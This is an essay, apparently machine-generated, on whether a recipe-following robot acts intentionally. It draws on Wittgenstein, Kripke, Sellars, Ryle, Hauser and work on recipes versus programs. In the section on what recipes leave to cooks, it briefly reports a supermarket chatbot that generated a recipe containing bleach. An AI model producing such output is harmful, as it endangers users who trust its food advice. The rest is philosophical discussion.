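# Can a Robot Following a Recipe Act Intentionally? Rules, Triggers and Human Preferences

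## The soup, the robot and the argument

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, for a reason the agent has. Whether a machine ever acts intentionally is disputed in both the philosophy of action, which asks how doing something differs from having it merely happen, and the philosophy of mind, which asks what it takes to have beliefs, wants and purposes. Cooking is a convenient test case because a person and a robot can follow the same recipe and make the same soup. One side holds that only the person made the soup on purpose, because human needs and tastes guided the person's steps, while programmed triggers set off the robot's. The other side replies that needs and tastes serve a function, and that engineers could build something into a machine to serve the same function.

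### One recipe, one cook, three robots

Suppose a soup recipe includes the step "at minute 20, add 8 g of salt." The writer assumed unsalted stock, but today's stock already contains 5 g of salt. Adding 8 g would put 13 g in the pot, while adding 3 g would give the 8 g the writer intended.

Four different cooks could be standing at the stove, and for now all that matters is what each has inside.

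The human cook has a body that needs food, water and some salt. She has a tongue that can taste how salty the stock is, and likes and dislikes from years of eating. She also has beliefs, such as that the stock came salted if she read the label, and some idea of who is coming to dinner.

The step robot has a stored list of fixed steps, each set off by a condition called a trigger, whatever the step leads to. When the timer reaches minute 20, for example, the robot drops 8 g of salt into the pot. Its sensors are a timer, a thermometer and a scale. *Recipes, Beyond Computational Procedures* (Tuccini, Corti and colleagues, 2020) explains why a cooking machine needs sensors. Someone doing sums with pencil and paper can stop for lunch and still get the same answer, but cake batter left for half an hour between blending and beating will have begun to separate. A kitchen program therefore has to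 take in readings from outside, including the passage of time. Nothing in the step robot's program refers to salt already in the stock.

The rating robot has a statistical model that predicts a soup's score from its description. The robot's makers fitted the model to scores that diners gave to earlier soups. The robot also has a sensor for the salt in the pot, and a routine that runs the possible next steps through the model and selects the one with the highest predicted score.

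The need robot has the recipe too, but it must also keep three internal conditions within limits: its battery charge, motor temperature and joint wear. Sensors track these conditions, and a routine works out which is most pressing and what to do about it. A simpler system of this kind already exists in simulation. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that must meet three competing needs from the resources of a virtual world to stay "alive". The agent doesn't cook, but it has internal needs, which the step robot lacks.

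### Two meanings of "intentionality"

The obvious word for what is in dispute is "intentionality", and it is a bad one, because it has two meanings.

In philosophy, "intentionality" usually means aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things. The cook's belief that the stock is salty, for example, is about the stock. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874, made three claims about it. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have a peculiar status, which Brentano called "intentional inexistence" and which scholars still argue over. The third is that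 intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

The peculiar status is easiest to see where the target does not exist. As Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, points out, nobody can ride a horse that does not exist, but a person can perfectly well want to ride a unicorn. In the same way, nobody can stir a soup that was never made, though a cook may long for one. (A printed recipe is about soup too, but only because people write and read it that way, which philosophers call derived as opposed to original intentionality.)

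In everyday speech, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. The cook intends to make soup on Friday, she adds salt that day with the intention of bringing out the carrots, and she adds the salt intentionally. She can have the plan for Friday before she starts cooking, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Donald Davidson's work on action adds that behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. If the cook never read the label and adds the full 8 g, the same movement of her hand is both adding salt, which she does on purpose, and oversalting the soup, which she does by accident.

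People confuse aboutness with purpose partly because an intention is itself about something. The cook's intention to salt the soup is a mental state directed at the soup, so it has intentionality, and it is easy to conclude that only intentions do. Beliefs, hopes, fears and hunches have intentionality too. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, warn against this mistake in research on how people interpret robots. They cite the philosopher John Searle's remark that in English "intending is just one form of intentionality among many". The confusion is less likely in German, which has two quite different words, *Intentionalität* for aboutness and *Absicht* for intention.

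The confusion can also start with purpose. If someone asks why the cook added only 3 g, the natural answer is that she believed the stock held 5 g and wanted 8 g in all. Her belief is about the stock and her want is about the soup, so this explanation of a deliberate act cites two states with aboutness. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) builds this link into its definition of an intentional agent as an entity that can act towards goals on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires. The first "intentional" refers to purpose and the second to aboutness. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, goes further and explains "intentionality" itself as acting from beliefs and desires, so it uses the philosopher's word for aboutness to mean purpose.

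A mental state can have aboutness without being something a person does on purpose, though. For example, the cook's belief that the stock is salty is about the stock, but the cook doesn't believe it on purpose.

The double meaning can make two papers seem to contradict each other when they are mostly discussing different things. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) use the word to mean a pattern of purposeful behaviour. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. Designers can raise or lower the result by changing how much the system remembers, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses tools. An imagined assistant that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, in the second-highest of five bands. The scheme has not yet been tested on real systems, and Chiappetta and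 Mahari say plainly that they are not attributing consciousness or moral agency to anything.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses "intentionality" to mean aboutness, and denies that large language models have any of their own. Keshet compares them to a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading seems to be about the air in the room, but only because people made the device and read it that way. A wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. A contract-drafting system could get a high score from Chiappetta and Mahari and still, on Keshet's view, have no aboutness of its own.

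It is safest, then, to use "intentionality" for aboutness and "intentional action" for doing something on purpose. The dispute over the soup concerns intentional action, but aboutness matters because a cook who acts for a reason seems to need beliefs and desires about the soup.

### Two ways of acting on human preferences

"The robot doesn't act on human preferences" can also mean two things. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice, and changes the choice when the outcomes change. A person can act from her own preferences, as the cook does when she eats alone and salts the soup to her taste. An agent can also serve someone else's preferences, as the cook does when she uses less salt for a guest who likes bland food.

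The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on this difference in a proposal for designing AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement and should pursue ours. Under this proposal, a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Russell compares this to the problem of getting an employee to work for the employer's benefit, but notes that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own that the employer has to bargain with.

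The rating robot is a modest kitchen version of such a machine. It acts on human preferences in the sense that it serves them, and it does little else. Nothing in its description so far gives it likes of its own to act from.

The word "human" also causes some trouble. If acting on human preferences means acting from one's own preferences as a human being, then trivially no robot does it, because no robot is a human being. The argument needs the stronger claim that a machine has no likes or needs of its own, of any kind, to guide its steps.

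### The argument

With the words sorted out, the case against the robot runs as follows.

1. To act intentionally is to act for an end that counts for the agent.
2. In cooking, ends count because of needs and tastes.
3. A programmed machine has triggers but no needs or tastes.
4. Any purpose its steps serve belongs to its makers and users.
5. So it does not act intentionally.

Premise 1 is close to List's definition of an agent as something that acts towards goals from beliefs and desires, but the phrase "counts for the agent" adds a requirement. Whether the soup turns out well has to matter to the agent, so a goal that merely describes where the behaviour tends to end up is not enough. Theories of intentional action differ on whether this requirement is right.

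Premise 2 states what the difference is when the action is cooking. A need is a condition that a system must keep within limits to go on existing or working, and a taste is a liking for some flavours or results over others. People cook because they have to eat and because they like some things better than others. *The Taste(s) of a Recipe*, a philosophical essay on recipes, starts from the idea that we cook to have certain taste experiences that we value. The conclusion follows only if "because" in premise 2 means "only because". If ends in the kitchen could also count for some third reason, a machine with no needs or tastes might still have an end that counted for it.

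People who build or study artificial agents generally accept something like premise 3, at least as a description of the present. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) reviews how engineers might borrow from interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state. It reports that artificial agents typically cannot regulate themselves as organisms do and rely on objectives that come from outside. The review limits this claim to what is typical at present. Premise 3 has no such limit, and it covers the rating robot and the need robot as well as the step robot.

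Premise 4 answers the objection that the step robot has a purpose because its movements produce soup. On this view, the movements do serve a purpose, but it isn't the robot's, because people put it there. A recent version of this view draws on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a horse develops and regulates itself according to its own nature, while an artefact works towards ends that others have imposed. Once an end is imposed, certain means become necessary, as heating the pot does when somebody wants soup. The paper also allows that complex artefacts will do things no designer foresaw, so the end can belong to the makers even if they didn't predict every step. Searle takes a similar view of meaning. As Allen reports it, a computer running a program has beliefs only in a sense borrowed from the people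 who use it.

Like the soup argument, Keshet's case against language models rests on a requirement that the machine doesn't meet. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent needs intentionality of its own and the capacity to take its actions as its own, which together amount to the free will that responsibility requires. Language models have neither, so they are not fit subjects of praise or blame. The soup argument differs in that it is about acting on purpose rather than responsibility, and the machine lacks needs and tastes rather than meaning. Someone could therefore accept either argument and reject the other.

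### The counterargument

The reply leaves premises 1 and 2 alone and disputes premise 3. Low reserves cause hunger, hunger sends the animal looking for food, and eating ends it. A liking for salty soup ranks the saltier bowl above the blander one and makes the person more likely to choose it. Neither description mentions flesh or nerves. If these descriptions are complete, then anything with a state in the same role has the need or the liking, and an engineer could build a machine with such states. That machine would have ends that counted for it by the same standard that makes the cook's ends count for her. Premise 4 would then be in doubt too, since at least some of the purposes behind the machine's steps would be its own.

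This reply is based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that realises it. Those who give the reply concede that the step robot's timer and scale don't amount to a taste for soup. Their natural example is the need robot. The rating robot is a more awkward case, because the likings in its model are the diners'.

Whether functionalism allows a machine to have beliefs and desires depends on how one defines "role". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several accounts of belief and desire to language agents, AI systems built around a language model. It concludes that a wide range of those accounts, including functionalist ones, allow such systems to have beliefs and desires. The systems can qualify if the role consists of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. Psychofunctionalists, who look for the inner organisation of human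 psychology, may deny that they qualify, because the inside of a language agent is so unlike the inside of a person. A defender of the counterargument therefore has to say what role a need or a taste plays and how closely a machine must copy it.

Solms and colleagues present their simulated agent as one that already has something at stake. They argue that a language model loses nothing by giving a false answer, whereas their agent moves closer to its own demise when it draws the wrong conclusion about how to meet its needs. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, they say the design is meant to make the agent "give a damn". They also claim more than the counterargument requires, since they hold that the agent registers its failures as distressing feelings. The *Interoceptive machine framework* recommends building the same general kind of self-regulation into machines but disclaims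 any suggestion that they have experiences, now or later. So people who agree on the engineering can disagree about whether the machine feels anything, and that disagreement is relevant here if a goal can matter to an agent only when the agent feels something.

Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a mind's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's internal states mean anything to it. A defender of the soup argument could extend this reply to needs by saying that a number in a register may do all the regulating that hunger does, and send the need robot to its charger in time, without it mattering to the robot whether it gets there.

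## Conforming to a rule and following a rule

Anything whose behaviour matches a rule conforms to it, whatever the cause. Following a rule also requires behaving that way because the rule requires it, with some grasp of what would be a mistake. When the step robot drops 8 g of salt into the pot at minute 20, it does what the recipe requires, as would a cook who hadn't read the label on the stock. Someone who sides with the cook can accept this but still argue that only she follows the recipe, while the robot merely conforms to it.

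Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law, a capacity he calls a will. A spoon that slips off the counter falls according to the law of gravity, but no idea of that law plays a part in the fall. The cook's idea of "add 8 g", by contrast, is part of the reason 8 g goes into the pot.

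The step robot is an awkward case for Kant's contrast. Unlike the spoon, it stores its instruction. If someone changes the stored 8 to a 5, the pot gets 5 g of salt, whereas editing a physics textbook doesn't change how a spoon falls. In that causal sense, the robot adds 8 g because of the rule. But it shows no grasp of what would be a mistake. If someone took the pot away at minute 19, the robot would drop the salt on the hob a minute later and carry on with its next step.

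Mistakes in cookery are also of a special kind. In remark 320 of *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of notes, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks why the rules of cookery don't seem arbitrary when the rules of grammar do. He answers that cookery is defined by its end and speaking isn't. Someone who cooks by the wrong rules cooks badly, but someone who follows rules other than those of chess is playing another game.

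A cook can therefore go wrong in two ways, by departing from the recipe's wording or by spoiling the soup. The cook who adds only 3 g of salt to the salted stock departs from the wording but makes better soup than the step robot, which follows the wording and adds too much salt.

### The regress of interpretations

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) famously argues that following a rule can't consist in interpreting it. Unlike the robot, the cook interprets the recipe: she reads the words, works out what they mean and acts on the result. If the argument is right, this difference can't be what makes her a rule-follower.

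The argument uses the example of a pupil who is learning to write number series on command. The teacher sets exercises and tests up to 1000, and the pupil does well. But when the teacher asks for "+2" beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and claims to be going on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit the pupil's understanding of the command (add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000) just as well as the teacher's.

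The teacher may protest that the order meant writing 1002 after 1000. But the teacher probably never thought of that step, and certainly not of every later one, such as writing 100036 after 100034. The teacher had in mind something like "always write the next number but one", and the two of them disagree about what follows from those words at each point.

The same trouble arises with the salt, and it gets worse if every instruction needs an interpretation:

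1. A cook can take "add 8 g of salt" in more than one way. It might mean 8 g for the pot or 8 g for each litre.
2. Suppose that following an instruction always requires an interpretation that settles which way to take it.
3. An interpretation replaces one form of words with another, such as "add 8 g for the whole pot".
4. A cook can take the new words in more than one way too. The whole pot might mean the soup as it stands at minute 20 or the smaller amount left after it has boiled down.
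5. By step 2, the new words need an interpretation of their own, and so do the words that express that one. The cook never gets to the salt.

This creates a paradox as well as a delay. Under a strange enough interpretation, any amount of salt agrees with the instruction, and under another the same amount conflicts with it, so agreement and conflict stop meaning anything. Wittgenstein blames the assumption in step 2. Since people do follow rules, there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and they show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

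Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. A walker has learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and now reacts to this one. An imagined critic objects that this explains only how the walker came to react this way, not what going by the sign consists in. Wittgenstein replies that it involves more than training, because a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. For the same reason, he holds that there couldn't have been just one occasion in history on which one person followed a rule. He also says that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. If it were, the pupil who wrote 1004 would be right simply because he thought he was.

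### Knowing how, and the dance of the bees

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a parallel argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to conclude that knowing how to cook isn't the same as knowing a list of truths about cooking. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a proposition about how to act and then acting on it. On that view, a chef would have to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking from it. But people can also consider a recipe well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever start.

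Cooking without considering anything isn't enough to make the robot's performance intelligent on Ryle's account. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, yet we don't call either performance intelligent. Ryle argues that an intelligent agent applies standards to what it does and doesn't merely meet them. A person acting from bare habit does the same thing each time, whereas a skilled person is still learning and adjusts each attempt based on the last. The step robot is like the clock by this test, because it could oversalt every soup without changing how it cooks.

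The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wanted to know how anyone comes to follow rules. "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) begins with a regress. Suppose that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its words. The learner would first have to understand those rules, and would need another language to understand them in. That language has rules too, so learning it would require a third language, and so on.

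Sellars's solution is a kind of behaviour between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and performs a dance directing other bees to it. The bee neither intends to produce the dance nor consults a rule, but its movements don't form a dance by accident. Bees tend to make these turns and wiggles in this order because dancing in that pattern helped earlier bees to survive. The pattern as a whole therefore helps to explain each movement, though no bee has the pattern in mind.

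Sellars thought that training could produce pattern-governed behaviour in a child, as natural selection did in the bee. He later defined it, in 1974, as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and weakened the tendency to depart from it, and not because of an intention to show it. A child can learn to speak correctly in this way before being able to state any rule. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, takes the main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality. That goes further than Sellars's definition, which implies only that behaviour can have a rule-like pattern without an intention behind it.

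Sellars later distinguished rules about what somebody ought to do from rules about only how something ought to be. A clock's chimes ought to sound on the quarter hour, but the duty to make sure they do falls on the people who make and repair clocks, not on the clock. Similarly, 8 g of salt ought to land in the pot at minute 20, and the robot's makers ought to build it so that this happens. The robot can therefore behave correctly or incorrectly even if it follows no rule.

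It is less clear whether the step robot's behaviour is also pattern-governed. Its makers wrote its steps, and no reinforcement shaped them. The rating robot comes closer because diners' scores shaped its model's predictions about soup, though they shaped the steps it takes only indirectly. Sellars's account may not be precise enough to decide such cases. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves without clearly explaining what those moves are.

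### Eighty grams of salt

Wittgenstein noticed that people often talk about a machine as though its parts could move in only one way, forgetting that they might bend, break or melt. People who talk this way are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for a way of moving. For example, the step robot's salt valve releases 8 g every time in a drawing, but the real valve can stick.

Saul Kripke turned this gap between ideal and real machines into an argument. It grew out of his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which presents a sceptical puzzle about people. Kripke called the puzzle Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many philosophers now call the position "Kripkenstein", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*. The book is still debated four decades on, and Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, reckons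 that it has generated almost as much writing as *Philosophical Investigations*.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, presents the puzzle using Kripke's own example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, which would make 5 the right answer. All their past sums fit quus as well as plus, and if they remember telling themselves "I mean plus", the sceptic asks what they meant by that.

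Kripke applied the same thought to machines in a footnote to the book and in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of the lecture. The question is what makes it true that a machine multiplies. The answer can't be that it gives the product of any two numbers, because no machine with limited storage can do that. A more promising answer is that the machine carries out an ideal program for multiplying, one with no limit on storage. But real machines carry out ideal programs imperfectly, and the machine's outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product below some enormous number and zero above it.

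Kripke's main point is that we can't show that a machine follows the rule for multiplication by saying it would always give the product if it never broke down. A machine has broken down only if it isn't doing what it should, and that depends on which program it is meant to carry out. The same output can be a fault under one program and correct under another. The machine's physics doesn't determine which program it is meant to carry out, so its behaviour alone can't establish which rule it follows.

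Suppose the step robot has made 500 soups with 8 g of salt in each, and at minute 20 of the next one a valve sticks and the robot drops in 80 g. Everyone in the kitchen will say that it has gone wrong, because they are judging it by the recipe. But relative to an odd program with the instruction "add 8 g for the first 500 soups and 80 g after that", the robot has worked perfectly, and it would have been faulty if it had added 8 g again. We can't show that the recipe is the right standard by pointing out that the robot would have added 8 g if the valve hadn't stuck, because that already assumes that the sticking was a fault.

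Several readers commenting on Feser's post objected that an engineer could just open the robot up and look. One, who had been a programmer for ten years, granted that inputs and outputs are ambiguous but said that logic gates, the basic switching circuits in a computer, are not. Another reader replied that a part that burns out may be doing its job, since fuses are meant to burn out.

Both readers have a point. An engineer who finds a worn valve and an 8 in the memory can explain why 80 g fell and predict what the robot will do next, which is more than anyone could learn from watching the pot. The odd program then looks very far-fetched. But the worn valve is a fault only because somebody wanted a valve that would release 8 g. Suppose instead that the valve is fine and the memory holds an 80 because a programmer typed an extra zero. The robot has then done just what its program says, and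 the mistake is the programmer's. (Whether the program itself has malfunctioned in such a case is a further matter. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it.)

Either way the soup is inedible. The purpose of cooking, to which Wittgenstein appeals in *Zettel*, is enough to judge the soup a failure, but not to determine whether the valve, the program or the programmer was at fault. Finding that out requires knowing what the people who built and programmed the robot wanted it to do.

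The sceptic can ask the same questions about the cook, although this seems to help her side. If she tips in 80 g, she will probably gasp and say that she meant to add 8. The sceptic will then ask what makes it true that by "8" she meant eight. The obvious difference is that the robot has makers whose intentions could settle which rule it follows, and the cook has none. Natural selection may not settle it for her. Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, argues that for any program evolution might have given people, there is another that would have helped them survive equally well. That would also be a problem for Sellars's bees, if selection had to settle exactly which pattern their dance ought to follow. So if Kripke is right, something other than behaviour, circuitry or evolution has to fix which rule the cook follows, but the argument doesn't show that she has it and the robot could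 not.

Kripke aimed the argument at functionalism, on which the reply about needs and tastes depends, but it isn't obvious that the argument works against that reply. Burgess finds it persuasive against the view that minds are like programs running on brains, but can't see how it would work against the view that defines mental states by their typical causes and effects, which is how the reply treats hunger. Some philosophers deny that the argument works even against the program view. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the standard account of computing a function is enough to escape Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

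### The pocket calculator

Anyone who says a programmed device could never follow a rule has to deal with Larry Hauser's pocket calculator, Cal. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, Hauser (1993) gives this argument: calculating is thinking, Cal calculates, and therefore Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises but want to reject the conclusion.

Hauser argues that any test a critic uses to exclude Cal must apply to people as well. If the test is consciousness, nobody can check that anyone else passes it. If it is having a will of one's own, people can't show that they pass without appealing to an inner sense of freedom, which is as private as consciousness. A test based on causal links between words and things could exclude people too, since someone blind from birth can still use the word "red" to mean something. Hauser also rejects the objection that Cal has too few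 other abilities. A laptop running Cal's procedure would do the same sums in the same way, so it would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't just because the laptop can also do other things.

Hauser says that Cal "follows" the same addition procedure as a person, without asking whether Cal follows the procedure or only conforms to it. He adds that it is enough if a person could carry out Cal's procedure by hand, since the person would then be calculating. But this shows only that somebody could follow the procedure. The same steps can happen in a device that cannot notice anything, whereas a person working through them with pencil and paper can notice a forgotten carry and go back.

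Kripke's point also casts doubt on the second premise, that Cal calculates. One reader of Feser's post describes a Texas Instruments calculator that shows "Error" when numbers get too big. It might be adding and failing above 10<sup>99</sup>, or it might be succeeding at "querraddition", which is the same as addition up to that size and gives "Error" beyond it. People say it adds because its makers built it to add and its owners use it for that.

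The computer scientist William Rapaport objected to Hauser's argument on different grounds at a conference in 1991. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) presents both sides. Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates, and that Cal thinks if "thinking" means having at least one mental ability. But he argues that Cal doesn't think in a fuller sense, because it doesn't know what adding is and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers. Hauser replies that this is a difference in amount, not meaning, just as Lake Michigan holds far more water than a glass but both contain water in the same sense.

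The glass comparison works only if the simple device has at least a little of the relevant ability. Rapaport tests this by making the calculator simpler and simpler, until it is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He suspects that the boundary lies between physical devices that run a program and things that merely have one written on them. That would group the step robot with the calculator and the printed recipe with the cardboard. The difference is real, and it fits the earlier point that the robot's stored number affects what it does. But running a program still falls short of grasping what would be a mistake.

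That last requirement meets Hauser's demand for fair treatment better than the tests he rejects. People show that they meet it by correcting themselves, objecting to other people's mistakes and accepting correction. A cook who is daydreaming as she measures the salt may not be thinking about mistakes, but she will usually recognise one when somebody points it out.

A machine could do some of this too, which is a problem for anyone who says "never". Suppose engineers give the step robot a second scale under the pot and a routine that compares the salt that fell with the stored amount. When 80 g lands in the soup, the robot stops, reports an error and starts again with a fresh pot. It now treats some of its own performances as wrong and does something about them. Anyone who calls this only a thin imitation of grasping a mistake has to say what is missing, and "it is programmed" isn't an answer.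 Hauser's argument does establish that anyone who rules out all programmed devices needs a reason that doesn't also rule out people.

### Whether the regress helps the robot

The regress of interpretations gives the robot's defenders their best support. The cook does not interpret every instruction before following it, and she couldn't, because each interpretation would itself need interpreting. In the end she simply reacts as she has learned to react. If following a rule did require interpreting it first, the robot would be ruled out. Wittgenstein writes that when he has run out of justifications, he has reached bedrock and his spade is turned, and all he can say is "This is simply what I do." When he obeys a rule, he does not choose, but obeys it "blindly".

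That sounds a lot like a trigger. The cook sees "add 8 g" and reaches for the salt, just as the robot's valve opens when its timer reaches minute 20. The soup argument therefore can't rest only on the claim that something sets off the robot's steps without interpretation, because the same is true of the cook at some point in everything she does.

Being useful in a practice isn't enough to make the robot a rule-follower. In Wittgenstein's example, a walker's reaction to a signpost counts as going by the sign only because there is a custom of using signposts. The signpost is part of that custom too, but it doesn't follow anything, and the step robot may be more like the signpost than the walker. Wittgenstein also imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a board and make the moves of a chess game. An onlooker would say that they were playing chess. But suppose they instead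 yelled and stamped their feet in a sequence that could be translated into the same moves. Wittgenstein asks what right anyone would have to call that a game. Even behaviour that matches the rules move for move may not settle whether anyone is following them.

The cook also learned her blind reactions through the kind of teaching Wittgenstein describes, in which a teacher gets someone to continue a pattern by expressing agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. Besides reacting, a learner taught this way can correct the next learner, or tell her teacher when he has made a mistake. The step robot can do none of this, and the version with the second scale can do only a little. It can catch 80 g when the stored number is 8, but if the stored number is 80, it will accept the ruined soup and reject a good one.

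As a defender of the robot could point out, the cook's standards also came from other people, and her ability to check herself is limited too. But she has to eat her soup, so an oversalted pot is bad for her whether or not anybody has written down a limit. The robot has no use for the soup. Engineers could add more checks, including one on the finished soup, but each would compare the soup with a figure that somebody has supplied.

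## What a recipe leaves to the cook

Many recipes don't specify an amount. A soup recipe is more likely to include "season to taste" than "add 8 g of salt". With that instruction, the cook would have tasted the salted stock, added about 3 g and made a good soup, while the step robot would have had nothing to carry out. The vaguer instruction works better here because it leaves the amount to someone who can taste the soup.

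### Recipes and programs

Tuccini and colleagues argue that recipes are not a kind of computer program. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing, which he modelled on a person working with pencil and squared paper. At each moment, the symbols in view and the person's state of mind determine what the person writes next. The result therefore depends only on the program and the starting symbols, not on where the person works or how long the job takes. The shapes of the symbols don't matter either. Someone could swap the symbols 3 and 7 throughout, and the sum would still be right once they were swapped back.

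Cooking is different in all three respects. A robot that consistently swapped salt and sugar would ruin the soup even though it could tell them apart. The surroundings matter because a robot can inject air into a batter exactly as instructed and still get the wrong density if it ignores atmospheric pressure. Time matters because cake batter separates if the cook leaves it to go to lunch.

Factories make cakes by following a program. Tuccini and colleagues quote an industrial recipe for Jaffa cakes that calls for 69.52 parts of fresh egg to 100 of flour, and for a batter density of about 0.88 grams per cubic centimetre at around 19°C. They contrast it with a BBC meat sauce recipe for students, in which the cook fries bacon "until beginning to crisp", cooks the mince "until well browned" and seasons with salt and pepper. Almost anyone can follow the second recipe in almost any kitchen, without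 precise instruments.

Industrial robots can follow the first because they have sensors. Tuccini and colleagues call these sensors "oracles", Turing's name for an outside source of answers that a machine can consult but not alter. They think sensors close the gap between recipe and program only in a controlled setting, where engineers have limited what can vary. An ordinary kitchen would need too many sensors. A robot might make the meat sauce in a specially prepared room, but they doubt that a single robot could make every recipe on the BBC website in any kitchen from the instructions alone. They consider the obstacle formal as well as practical.

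The contrast between cooking and arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't distinguish robots from human cooks. A recipe doesn't guarantee the result for a human either, since a cake recipe that works at sea level can fail at high altitude. And some programs aren't like a sum on paper. A thermostat's program, for example, takes new readings for as long as it runs. An oracle is an odd model for a thermometer, because an oracle's answers are fixed in advance, while the temperature of a pan depends partly on what the cook has just done. The formal obstacle therefore seems to apply to the 1936 model but not to programs with sensors. The practical claim remains, and it depends on how much a robot would have to notice and know.

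### "Until browned" and "season to taste"

Tenenberg (2025), in *An ethnography of reason*, watched someone cook a grilled cheese sandwich and wrote down what the recipe left out. The recipe calls for "medium heat", which depends on the stove, and for "generously" buttered bread, which depends on the eater. It doesn't specify that the pan should stay on the burner, or which of the pan's two surfaces is the "skillet bottom".

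Tenenberg, a former professional cook, made the sandwich with dense rye bread and two slices of cheese instead of the recipe's one. The bread soon seemed likely to burn before the cheese melted, so Tenenberg put a lid on the pan. Under the recipe, the second slice of bread would already have been on top, but it would have shielded the cheese from the heat under the lid, so Tenenberg left it off until the cheese had melted. After smelling slight burning, Tenenberg looked underneath and flipped the sandwich. It came out crisp, with a good balance of bread and cheese, because Tenenberg had changed the order of the recipe's steps.

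Tenenberg is an experienced cook who set out to show that people don't follow instructions the way computers run programs, and making one sandwich can't show how cooks in general think. Still, most of what Tenenberg supplied was either common knowledge about cooking or information about that particular pan, and it isn't obvious that a machine couldn't acquire both.

The wording of recipes also leaves gaps. *The Proof is in the Almond Cookies* (Van Trijp, Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) points out that "mix thoroughly" has no object, and that "put two eggs in a bowl" leaves the reader to crack the eggs and throw away the shells. In the paper's cookie recipe, "the dough" first appears in the fifth instruction, with no mention that the butter, sugar and flour have become dough.

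Readers also have to know when not to follow a recipe. In *Delectable Knowledge*, Schön (2025) recalls that in 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's chatbot generated a recipe for "rice surprise" that contained bleach. Schön attributes the lack of harm to users' own knowledge of food.

To follow "until browned", a cook has to keep looking, recognise the colour in whatever light the kitchen has, and stop before the food burns. Two cooks will usually agree on whether mince has browned. "Season to taste" is harder because the right amount depends on what somebody likes, and the phrase doesn't specify whose taste counts. A sensor can measure the salt in the pot, but that measurement isn't enough to determine how much there should be.

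A cook can decide what counts as done and leave a machine to detect when the food reaches that point. *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that generates pictures of a dish at several stages of cooking and lets the user pick the one that looks right. The system then uses a camera to compare the real food with the chosen picture, and stops cooking when the match is closest.

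### Does the recipe fix the flavour?

Perhaps the recipe itself sets the standard, since a carbonara ought to taste like carbonara. The philosopher Davide Bordini argues against this in *The Taste(s) of a Recipe*. (Bordini's subject is flavour, not whether anybody likes it.)

Bordini first imagines a chewable pill that tastes exactly like matzo, the unleavened bread eaten at Passover. The pill isn't matzo, so having the same flavour isn't enough to make two things instances of one recipe. It isn't necessary either. Suppose a couple near Naples make pizza margherita exactly as an ancestor did in 1800, with the same tools, the same oven and ingredients from the same farm. Changes in the climate and land since then have altered the water, tomatoes and yeast, so the pizza now tastes quite different. Intuitively, the recipe is the same even though its flavour has changed.

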